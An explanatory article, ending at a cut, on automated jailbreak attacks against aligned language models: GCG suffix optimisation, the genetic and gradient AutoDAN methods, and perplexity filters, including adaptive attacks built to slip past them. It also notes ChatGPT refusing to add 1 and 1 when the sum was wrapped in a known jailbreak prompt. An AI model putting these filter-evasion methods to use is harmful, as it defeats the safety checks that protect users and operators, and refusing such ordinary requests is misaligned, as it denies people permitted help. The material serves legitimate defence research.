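# AutoDAN and the automated generation of adversarial prompts against aligned language models

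## Jailbreaks as a search problem

In October 2023, two research groups independently published methods named AutoDAN for attacking safety-trained language models. Each method automatically writes a readable prompt that makes a model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The method from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), here called genetic AutoDAN, evolves a population of candidate prompts with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. The method from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), here called gradient AutoDAN, writes a prompt from left to right and uses gradients from the model under attack to help choose each piece.

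Both groups were responding to a paper published in July 2023. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treated writing adversarial prompts as an optimisation problem that a computer can work on unattended. Both AutoDAN methods take their objective from that paper.

### Tokens and refusals

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If the text so far is $x_{1:n}$, the probability of a particular continuation of $H$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

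$$p(x_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(x_{n+i}\mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

A chatbot works the same way. The operator's instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and the answer so far form one sequence. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only special marker tokens separate the parts. The architecture doesn't isolate the user's text from the rest, so any word the user adds can shift the probabilities of the answer.

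A pretrained model continues text in whatever way its training data make likely, whether or not the result is harmful. Developers then train it further, on example answers and on human judgements of its own answers, until it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. In this literature, "aligned" refers only to roughly this behaviour.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned models with their unaligned versions and found that this extra training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Even without this training, forcing the unaligned version of the same model to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

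When Qi and colleagues forced aligned models to start from the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. They attribute this to training. People don't write example refusals that begin by complying and then back out, so the model gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad start.

A jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned model answer a request it was trained to refuse. The attacker is normally the user. Hofer and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else.

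People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. The best-known family, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, asks the chatbot to play a character who has no rules. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and found that the DAN family was the earliest and most widespread. Writing each new prompt takes ingenuity, and people post the good ones in public, where providers can also read them.

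Providers do seem to have read these prompts. The main families of prompts worked on the March 2023 version of ChatGPT 68.5% of the time on average. On the November version, about 71% of those prompts worked less than 10% of the time. The November version also refused to add 1 and 1 when the question was placed inside one of the blocked prompts, so it was probably reacting to the surrounding text rather than the question. But small changes in wording raised the most effective prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

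How well a hand-written prompt works also varies widely between models. Liu and colleagues tried a DAN prompt on three open models. It worked on 34% of requests with Vicuna-7B, 36% with Guanaco-7B, and only 2% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### Aiming at the opening

Zou and colleagues leave the harmful request unchanged and append a suffix of tokens that the attacker can choose freely. The attacker then searches for the suffix that makes a compliant answer most likely. This search needs a score that improves as a candidate suffix gets closer to working. Whether the model refused is useless as a score at the start, because nearly every candidate leads to a refusal and so gets the same score.

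The ideal number would be the total probability of every answer that fulfils the request. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, a follow-up by the first author of gradient AutoDAN, write this ideal down as

$$\min_{\theta}\;-\log\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}_x}p(y\mid\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the attack prompt and $\mathcal{Y}_x$ is the set of all successful answers to the request $x$. Nobody can compute it, since there are far too many possible answers to add up. An attacker could pick one complete answer and aim for that, but then the search insists on a single text where thousands would do, and the resulting suffix fits only one request.

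The compromise is to aim at the first few words. The attacker fixes a target opening $x^{\star}$, a short phrase that agrees to the request and restates it, and minimises the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is everything the model reads before answering, including the suffix, and $H$ is the length of the target opening in tokens. Suppose a developer had trained a model to refuse to give pancake recipes. The target opening would be "Sure, here is a pancake recipe". If the model gives that phrase a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9. If a better suffix raises the probability to one half, the loss drops to about 0.7. Two suffixes that both lead to a refusal can have different losses, so the search can favor the one with the lower loss.

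The target opening restates the request because, if it were only the word "Sure", a suffix could score well by changing the subject, for instance with an instruction to forget the recipe and tell a joke.

All this depends on the assumption that a model that has begun to comply will continue. Qi and colleagues provide good evidence for this with their forced-opening experiments, and they argue that the target-opening loss works because safety training is so shallow.

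Optimizing a prompt to make a model begin its answer as the attacker wants fails more often than the early success rates suggest. For *AdvPrefix*, Zhu and colleagues ran 800 attacks with Zou's method on four models and labelled the answers by hand, counting only complete, on-topic and realistic answers as successes. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2, a newer model from Google, rarely refused and typically began as the attacker wanted, then trailed off or produced something useless. Lowering the loss on the opening reduced refusals but increased useless answers by about as much. Useless answers remained frequent even when the researchers typed the opening into the model's answer themselves, which amounts to a loss of zero.

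A second difficulty is that a fixed target phrase may not match how a model usually begins its answers. Llama-3 tends to begin with "Here" and seldom with "Sure", so a search for "Sure, here is" pushes it toward a phrase it hardly ever uses. Changing only the target, to openings chosen to suit each model, raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 16% to 70%. A low success rate can therefore reflect a badly chosen target as easily as a robust model.

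The start of the output still matters in newer models that "think" in text before they answer, even though they have room to reconsider. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four such open-weight models. A simple linear classifier, given the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking, predicted with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% whether the model would eventually refuse or comply. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the thinking. The identity of the first word predicted almost nothing, so the start matters because of the state the prompt has left the model in. Forcing a particular first word is a cruder intervention, and these predictions don't show that it would work.

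### Greedy coordinate gradient

Once the loss is chosen, the attacker still has to find a suffix that makes it small. This is fairly easy with images, because the attacker can change pixel values slightly and follow the gradient. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly. A 20-token suffix over a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000 to the power of 20 possible values, and there are 640,000 ways to change just one token, too many to test at every step.

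Zou and colleagues' greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) method avoids testing every possible token swap by first estimating which swaps will lower the loss, then checking candidates exactly. The model represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. GCG treats these entries as continuous and estimates how the loss would change with a small nudge toward each other token. A single backward pass computes these estimates for every position and token. GCG then keeps the most promising replacements at each position. The original experiments kept 256, giving a shortlist of 5,120 swaps for a 20-token suffix.

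The gradient only describes the effect of a very small change, though, and a swap replaces one word with another, so many swaps on the shortlist are poor. GCG therefore draws 512 of them at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix, computes the true loss and keeps the suffix with the lowest loss. It then repeats the process from that suffix. Five hundred rounds require about 256,000 evaluations.

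GCG builds on earlier methods for fooling text classifiers. It differs from the most similar one, AutoPrompt, in considering swaps at all positions in each round rather than choosing one position beforehand. Despite this seemingly small difference, GCG made Vicuna-7B produce an exact harmful sentence for 88% of the sentences tested, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

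GCG's suffixes mostly look like gibberish because GCG chooses tokens by their loss, which doesn't measure whether the result reads as English. In the pancake model, suppose the shortlist for one position contains "kindly", "recipe" and a stray closing bracket, with exact losses of 5.9, 5.2 and 4.8. GCG picks the bracket because its loss is lowest. GCG also edits a string of fixed length in place, so a word can change while its neighbours stay the same. Zhu and colleagues point out that this suits language badly, because changing an early word can alter the meaning of everything after it, whereas changing one pixel barely affects a picture. Zou and colleagues did notice legible fragments in some suffixes, including one that was roughly an instruction on how to begin the answer. They had the impression that this happened more when they optimised against several requests and models together.

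### What a success rate refers to

GCG needs white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through them. Anyone can get this access to an open-weight model. With a commercial chatbot, the attacker usually has only black-box access, meaning they can send text and read the reply.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack works. Zou and colleagues counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt at the task, which leaves room for judgement. Many later studies only check the answer for refusal phrases, which *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes as significantly overestimating success. Zou's group also built a test set, AdvBench, with one part containing harmful sentences for the model to reproduce exactly and the other containing harmful instructions. Their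 paper gives 500 of each, but the set of instructions that Liu and colleagues and many others use has 520.

A prompt is universal to the extent that it works for many different requests. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for several requests and look for a token swap that lowers the total. They include a new request only once the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. They optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others, where it worked on 98% with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Oddly, the Llama-2 figure is higher than the 56% they got on that model by making a separate suffix for each request.

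Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that some GCG suffixes work on many unseen requests and others on few. They traced the difference to how strongly a suffix dominates the flow of information into the last template tokens before the answer begins. Ri and colleagues found that in the reasoning models they studied, the signal that predicts refusal rises sharply near the end of the prompt. The two groups studied different things, but both results place the decisive moment just before the model begins its output.

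Transfer is the success of a prompt on a model other than the one it was made on, and it is what turns a white-box method into a threat to commercial systems. It was also the most startling claim of the 2023 paper. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco and then tried them on 388 requests to commercial models of the time:

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
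|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as broken if at least one suffix in the collection worked, so it describes an attacker with several tries. The figures for GPT-3.5 are probably high because, as the researchers suggested, Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and attacks tend to transfer between a model and models trained to imitate it. The researchers also saw signs of overfitting, as transfer improved during the first half of the optimisation and then got worse, even though the loss on the source models kept falling.

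Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* and found that such suffixes transferred inconsistently. Models trained on preferences between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even when the researchers optimised suffixes directly against them, while models trained only on example answers, such as Vicuna, were easy to jailbreak. This fits poorly with the 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which did have preference training, and suggests that these numbers depend heavily on the set-up.

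Success rates still vary widely between models. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that one GCG configuration succeeded on 77% of requests with Mistral and 5% with Llama-3-8B, even though the attack had full access to both. The paper attributes the gap to Meta's safety training, which may be right, but the choice of target probably explains some of it. The attack aimed for "Sure, here is", which Zhu and colleagues had found to be a very poor fit for Llama-3. The evidence on transfer to stronger commercial models is clearer. Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG to prompt injection and reached a 24.1% success rate on the small open model Qwen3-4B, but the strings they made on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

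### Two answers to the gibberish problem

In the autumn of 2023, readable jailbreak prompts were scarce. Attackers could generate an endless supply of prompts automatically, but a perplexity filter, which checks for text that a language model finds improbable, could detect them. Both AutoDAN groups wanted to generate prompts automatically that read like ordinary text. They kept the existing loss, which is based on how likely the model is to begin its reply with a target opening, and changed how they searched for prompts that reduce it.

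Liu and colleagues expand the name as "Automatically generating DAN-series-like jailbreak prompts", and genetic AutoDAN starts with a hand-written DAN-type prompt and evolves variations of it. It uses no gradients, but it needs the model's probabilities to score each variation, so the search requires more than the text of the replies. Zhu and colleagues expand the name as "Automatically Do-Anything-Now". Gradient AutoDAN starts from nothing and adds one token at a time, scoring each candidate token for its effect on the target opening and for how naturally it continues the text.

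Zhu and colleagues list the genetic method among concurrent work. They write that genetic searches could jailbreak Llama-2 at high rates with readable prompts, which was still difficult with their own method. But the genetic searches needed human-written prompts to start from, and Zhu's group suspected that this would make the results less varied.

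## Perplexity and the first filters

Within two months of the GCG paper, two papers presented filters for catching GCG's suffixes: *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) and *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023). Both filters use perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. GCG's gibberish suffixes usually have higher perplexity than ordinary writing because each word is harder to predict from the ones before it.

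### The definition

*N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, defines perplexity as one over the probability of a text, adjusted for length by taking the $t$-th root, where $t$ is the number of tokens. Papers on jailbreaks usually write the same quantity with logarithms:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{t}p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)^{-1/t}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

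Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. The perplexity would be the same if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step.

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes improbable text score high. Dividing by $t$ stops long texts from scoring high just because they are long. Some papers omit one or the other. The first formula in Jain and colleagues' paper leaves out the division, although the filter they define a few lines later includes it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's report on protecting its own models, describes refusing text whose log-likelihood is above a threshold, which, taken literally, would refuse the most ordinary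 text and let gibberish through.

### Dilution

Perplexity is an average, so a long stretch of ordinary text can hide a short stretch of gibberish. If the first 90 tokens of a 100-token prompt are ordinary text with a probability of 1/20 each, and the last 10 are an adversarial suffix with a probability of 1/100,000 each, the perplexity of the whole prompt is about 47. Without the suffix it would be 20, but plenty of harmless prompts score well above 47.

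Scoring only the last ten tokens gives a perplexity of 100,000. Windowed perplexity applies this idea by cutting the prompt into short chunks, scoring each one and using the highest score. A twenty-token window that covers the suffix and ten ordinary tokens averages them together and gives about 1,400. A window of one or two tokens avoids this averaging, but it also reacts to every unusual name and typing error.

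The same arithmetic makes the whole-prompt score depend on the length of the request. If the attacker attaches the ten-token suffix to a request of ten tokens instead of ninety, the prompt's perplexity is again about 1,400, because there is less ordinary text to offset the same suffix.

### A threshold taken from AdvBench

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on five open models with six or seven billion parameters, using each model's own probabilities to score its input. For the attacks, they optimised 20-token GCG suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco together for 500 rounds. They set the whole-prompt filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, and the windowed filter's at the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in those requests. A harmful request without a suffix therefore always passed, which left the model to refuse it.

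The filters caught nearly all the attack prompts. Without them, the suffixes worked on 96% of requests with Guanaco, 79% with Vicuna and 70% with Falcon. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attack prompts on ChatGLM and none on the other models, and the windowed filter let through none on any model.

To measure false positives, the researchers ran the filters on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for comparing how helpful chatbots are:

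| Scoring model | Harmless prompts flagged, whole prompt | Harmless prompts flagged, ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues round this to about one prompt in ten and write that this is too many for a service to drop. The threshold is probably part of the problem. AdvBench requests are short English sentences that follow much the same pattern, so even the least predictable of them is fairly tidy prose. People who paste in a list or write in fragments can easily exceed a limit set at that level. A higher threshold would have let some of their prompts through, and it might still have caught nearly as many attacks, since GCG's suffixes have such high perplexity.

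### Adding perplexity to the attack

An attacker who knows about the filter can try to satisfy it during the search. Jain and colleagues built this adaptive attack by giving GCG a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

The target loss is GCG's usual one. The other term falls as the prompt becomes more predictable, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts.

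The pancake example shows what the weight does. Suppose the suffix there would have a log-perplexity of 6, 7 or 9 depending on whether "kindly", "recipe" or the closing bracket goes in:

| Candidate | Combined loss, α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "kindly" | 5.90 | 5.92 | **5.96** |
| "recipe" | 5.20 | **5.56** | 6.28 |
| closing bracket | **4.80** | 5.64 | 7.32 |

GCG picks the bracket when perplexity has no weight. At a weight of 0.2, it picks "recipe", a reasonable compromise. At 0.6, it picks "kindly", the most natural word but the least effective at producing the target opening.

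In the experiments, it was hard to pass both filters with a suffix that still worked. At a weight of 0.1, the attack nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter but passed the windowed filter only about 20% of the time. At higher weights, requests succeeded less often with a suffix than without one.

Shorter suffixes did somewhat better. At a weight of 0.1, ten-token suffixes worked on 52% of requests and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, compared with 32% and 17% for twenty-token suffixes and 34% and 27% for five-token suffixes. The paper doesn't report the share of prompts that both worked and passed the filter. If the two outcomes were independent, it would be about one in six for ten-token suffixes, which is still a problem for a defender if the attacker can keep trying.

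Jain and colleagues concluded that the optimiser couldn't achieve both goals at once. This may be because GCG changes one token at a time, and a sensible word among gibberish is still hard to predict from the words around it. Several words have to change before the text becomes fluent, and the steps in between may improve neither loss.

### Why text looked easier to defend than images

These results surprised Jain and colleagues because attackers who took the detector into account had broken the detectors proposed for image classifiers. An image has so many pixels to adjust that an optimiser can usually find changes that fool both the classifier and the detector. The researchers expected an image attack using a combined loss like theirs to succeed quickly.

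Attacking a language model also takes far more computation than attacking an image classifier. A single gradient computation can be enough to fool an image classifier, whereas the GCG attack they used needed 513,000 model evaluations over two models. They put the gap at five to six orders of magnitude. A defence that multiplies the attacker's work is therefore more useful for text. Allowing larger changes to an image gives the optimiser more freedom without extra computation, but each token added to a suffix enlarges the space that a random search has to cover on the same budget, so a longer suffix does not necessarily make the attack easier.

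They also argued that researchers had become too focused on defences that hold up when the attacker knows everything about them. Commercial systems such as Apple's Face ID get much of their security from keeping the model's parameters secret, and a chatbot provider can keep its filter secret too.

All of this depended on the weakness of the text optimisers of the time, as the paper acknowledges. It leaves open whether better ones would appear, but states that language models would then be in much the same position as image classifiers. Both AutoDAN methods came out the following month. By March 2024, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* had reported an adaptive attack that brought the perplexity of adversarial prompts well below that of natural ones, on the toy task of making a model write the word "purple".

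### Perplexity together with length

Alon and Kamfonas put more work into the harmless prompts, collecting about 175,000 from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions, instructions for training chatbots and requests about Python code. For attacks, they ran GCG on Vicuna-7B for 50 hours and got 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests. They also used 79 jailbreak prompts that people had written for GPT-4. They counted a prompt as an attack if it was written as one, whether or not it worked on a particular model.

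GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, computed all the perplexity scores. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200 except those that still had GCG's starting suffix, a row of twenty exclamation marks. Those prompts scored below 18, but they don't jailbreak anything. After a few exclamation marks, another one is easy to predict, so perplexity can be very low even for unnatural text.

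Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, because one odd word in a three-word message raises the average a lot. High scores were particularly common in code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols and languages other than English. Some one-word messages, such as "yes" or "continue", had no score because GPT-2 had no earlier token from which to predict them. These messages make sense as replies, but the filter processed them without the preceding conversation.

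A GCG prompt is rarely only a few tokens long, because it consists of a complete request plus a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length in tokens, using LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. Such a classifier can flag a perplexity of 2,000 in a prompt of 40 tokens but accept it in a prompt of three.

They compared it with plain thresholds using the F2 score, which combines recall $R$, the share of attacks caught, with precision $P$, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks. It gives more weight to recall:

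$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

| Filter | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

In the test set, the classifier caught 355 of the 359 real GCG attacks. Its F2 score implies no more than one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 harmless prompts, a far lower rate than Jain and colleagues got. The classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, but this takes only five points off the F2 score because the test set contained so few of them.

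The 99.1% success on GCG also covers only a narrow set of attacks. All the machine-made attacks came from one program with its default settings, so their lengths and perplexities fell within a compact region that the classifier could learn. Alon and Kamfonas note that a longer search could shift those values, and that the harmless prompts don't reflect everything people send to a chatbot.

### Labelling individual tokens

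In November 2023, Hu, Wu and colleagues proposed a method in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* that decides whether each token belongs to normal text or to an adversarial string. The method doesn't require choosing a window, and it shows where the adversarial string begins and ends.

It compares two explanations for every token. Under one, the token came from a language model, which gives it probability $p_{0,i}$. Under the other, someone drew it at random from all printable tokens, which gives every token the same probability $p_{1,i}$. The label $c_i$ is 0 for normal and 1 for adversarial, and the method looks for the labels that minimise

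$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\big[(1-c_i)\log p_{0,i}+c_i\log p_{1,i}\big]+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|c_{i+1}-c_i|+\mu\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

The sum with $\lambda$ penalizes each change of label from one token to the next. The sum with $\mu$ favors or disfavors the adversarial label in general. By default, Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 20 and $\mu$ to −1.

Say there are 50,000 printable tokens, and the language model gives a strange token a probability of one in five million. The token is a hundred times more likely under the random explanation, which adds 4.6 to the adversarial label's score on the logarithmic scale, and $\mu$ adds 1. If the token stands alone in the middle of a normal sentence, marking it as adversarial takes two label changes, which carry a penalty of 40, so it keeps its normal label. Ten such tokens in a row at the end of a prompt total 56 and need only one label change, with a penalty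 of 20, so the method flags them.

The method labels each token independently when $\lambda$ is zero and gives the whole prompt a single label when $\lambda$ is very large. At values in between, the length of the flagged stretch depends on the text. The method finds the best labelling quickly because it needs only one pass through the prompt in each direction. Hu and colleagues ignore the first token, which repeatedly caused false alarms because nothing comes before it. A second version gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, for each token and for the whole prompt.

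Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 harmful requests with GCG strings and 107 without. Using the smallest GPT-2 model, which runs on an ordinary processor, both versions of the method classified every prompt correctly. With the default settings, about 89% of the tokens they flagged were adversarial, and they found about 98% of the adversarial tokens.

The perfect score is weak evidence about false positives, however, because all the prompts without an attack were plain-language requests from Zou and colleagues' collection. The test included no code, mathematics or foreign-language text, the kinds of prompts that had caused Alon and Kamfonas the most trouble.

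### The choices behind a filter

Anyone who builds a perplexity filter has to choose a scoring model, the text to score, a threshold and what to do with flagged prompts. The published filters differ on all four, which makes their detection rates hard to compare.

The same text has a different perplexity under every model. *N-gram Language Models* gives an example with three simple models trained on the Wall Street Journal. One ignores context, one looks at the previous word and one looks at the previous two. On the same 1.5 million words of test text, their perplexities were 962, 170 and 109. A threshold that suits one scoring model is therefore meaningless for another, and differences in vocabulary make direct comparison worse. (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues later proposed word-sequence counts as a common yardstick for this reason.)

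Using the protected model itself may require almost no extra computation, since it computes these probabilities anyway. A separate small model can run in front of any chatbot, but it adds a delay. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a filter in its NeMo Guardrails software, reports that a larger version of GPT-2 takes an average of about a tenth of a second on a GPU and two seconds on a CPU.

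Jain and colleagues found that scoring text in 10-token windows worked best on average against suffixes of different lengths. Google's team preferred 20-token windows and scored only the part of the input an outsider could control, such as an incoming email. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, found that the best width ranged from 1 to 15 tokens, depending on the model. NVIDIA's filter scores the beginning and end of the prompt separately. It checks only prompts of more than 20 words, so it doesn't flag short messages, which often score high.

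The threshold determines how many attacks the filter catches and how many harmless inputs it blocks. Google's team chose thresholds that flagged about 1% of harmless emails. At those thresholds, the filter caught 75% of unreadable attack strings aimed at Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69% of those aimed at Gemini 1.5 Pro. NVIDIA set its default threshold, 1,845.65, at the second-lowest perplexity among 50 GCG prompts. Its documentation reports that the filter catches 49 of 50 GCG attacks, but that result follows from how NVIDIA chose the threshold, so it isn't evidence about new attacks. The false positive rate of 0.04%, on a collection of mostly English prompts, is more informative.

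Small differences in the false-positive rate matter when attacks are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter with Jain and colleagues' windowed rate of 8.9% stops about 89 harmless prompts for every attack it could catch, while a filter with a rate of 0.04% stops fewer than one.

No single threshold suits every kind of text. Google's report lists code, web addresses and mathematics as material that can naturally have high perplexity. NVIDIA recommends its filter only for English and warns of significantly more false positives on other languages and on code. Text in a language that was rare in the scoring model's training data will have high perplexity however well it is written, so a threshold tuned on English can block ordinary prompts in that language. Raising the threshold for everyone lets more of these prompts through, but it also lets attackers use prompts with higher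 perplexity.

A provider can respond to a flagged prompt without refusing it. Jain and colleagues suggest passing the prompt to a second defence, such as a model that paraphrases it, or using repeated flags to find malicious users. Someone whose harmless prompt is flagged may then get a slower or somewhat worse answer instead of no answer. Providers also have to decide what happens when the filter stops working. NVIDIA's software lets every request through if it can't reach the detector, and the user gets no error message.

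### Prompts that read normally

The high detection rates are all for unreadable strings. At the same thresholds, Google's filter caught 0% of attacks written in ordinary language. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark for attacks and defences, applied Jain and colleagues' filter to four models and found that GCG succeeded on at most 3% of requests. PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes readable prompts against another, still succeeded on 69% with Vicuna and 30% with GPT-4. An attack that joins a hand-written prompt to a short optimised suffix succeeded on 61% to 88%, depending on the model. This attack may have passed the filter more easily because the suffix is a small part of a long text.

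Another rule in NVIDIA's software instead flags text that is long and unusually predictable, as many hand-written jailbreaks are. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values. At the default setting it catches 31% of jailbreaks and flags 7.4% of harmless prompts. NVIDIA found that many of the false alarms resembled system prompts, which are also long and carefully written.

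*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of them at any threshold, and 346 of the attempts succeeded. The paper attributes this failure more to how people deploy such filters than to their design, since the filters were meant to catch only unreadable suffixes.

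## Genetic AutoDAN: evolving readable prompts

Genetic AutoDAN produces fluent prompts that pass a perplexity filter, although its objective doesn't include perplexity. It minimises the same target-opening loss as GCG. The prompts stay readable because the search starts from a jailbreak prompt that a person wrote, then exchanges whole sentences between versions of it, swaps words for near-synonyms and occasionally has a language model rewrite the text.

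Liu and colleagues leave the harmful request unchanged, as GCG does, but search for a complete jailbreak prompt of many sentences instead of a short suffix.

### A population of rewrites

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each one a fitness score. It builds the next generation mostly from the fitter candidates, by recombining pairs of them (crossover) and making occasional random changes (mutation). Then it scores the new generation and repeats. It needs no gradients, so it can search over text even though words can't change by small amounts.

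Researchers had already used genetic search to reword text so that it fooled classifiers. A month before the AutoDAN papers, *Open Sesame! Universal Black Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2023), by Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, applied it to jailbreaks, using only the model's text output. But that attack evolves suffixes made of tokens, and *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) notes that these suffixes often contain nonsense. Whether genetic search produces fluent text depends partly on whether it recombines tokens or sentences.

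Liu and colleagues start from one hand-written prompt of the DAN type and have GPT-4 rewrite it repeatedly at about the same length. The rewrites become the starting population. They need to stay close to the original, which already works on some models, but also differ from each other, because a genetic algorithm can only recombine differences already in the population. A language model can meet both requirements by changing the wording and sentence structure while keeping the meaning and the order of the argument.

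### Fitness and selection

The fitness of a prompt $J_i$ is the target-opening loss with its sign reversed. For a request $Q$ and a target opening $x^{\star}$, this is

$$S_{J_i}=-\mathcal{L}_{J_i}=\log p(x^{\star}\mid J_i,Q)$$

Fitness is never positive, and values closer to zero are better. The algorithm picks the parents of the next generation at random, with probabilities that depend on fitness:

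$$P_{J_i}=\frac{e^{S_{J_i}}}{\sum_{j}e^{S_{J_j}}}$$

Three prompts with fitness values of −1, −2 and −3 have selection probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because fitness is a logarithm, $e^{S}$ is the probability of the target opening, which is 37%, 14% and 5% for these prompts. A prompt's chance of being selected is therefore proportional to how likely it makes the target opening.

This strongly favours the best prompts. A prompt that gives the opening a probability of one half is 500 times as likely to become a parent as one that gives it one in a thousand. After a few rounds, most of the population may descend from one or two prompts.

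Before selecting parents, the algorithm copies the fittest 10% of prompts into the next generation unchanged, so that crossover and mutation cannot lose the best prompt found so far.

Later papers classify the method differently. *ForgeDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a proposed successor, describes it as a black-box attack that measures fitness by word overlap. The original paper contradicts both points, because it computes fitness from the model's probabilities. *CRaFT* (2026) more accurately calls the method "gray-box", between white-box and black-box.

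### Exchanging sentences

For crossover, the algorithm splits two parent prompts into sentences and chooses up to five breakpoints at random. For each segment between breakpoints, it gives one child the first parent's version and the other child the second's, with equal probability either way. Each pair of parents has a 0.5 probability of crossover, and otherwise both pass on unchanged.

Suppose the population consists of picnic invitations, and these are two of them:

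- "The picnic starts at noon. Bring a warm coat. Dogs are welcome. We will meet by the lake."
- "Our picnic begins at twelve. Pack something warm to wear. You may bring your dog. The lake is our meeting point."

With breakpoints after the first and third sentences, one child might be "The picnic starts at noon. Pack something warm to wear. You may bring your dog. We will meet by the lake." The other child gets the remaining sentences. Both children read normally because the parents make the same points in the same order. Crossing two unrelated invitations could easily produce one that gives the time twice and omits the place.

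Each child then has a 1% chance of mutation, in which GPT-4 rewrites it the same way it rewrote the original prompt. Liu and colleagues kept this rate low because the speed of the search would otherwise depend on how fast GPT-4 responds. *CRaFT*, which still used genetic AutoDAN for comparison in 2026, ran it with 16 prompts for 100 steps at the same mutation rate. A full run therefore averages at most about 16 rewrites, roughly as many as it takes to create the starting population.

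### Scoring words

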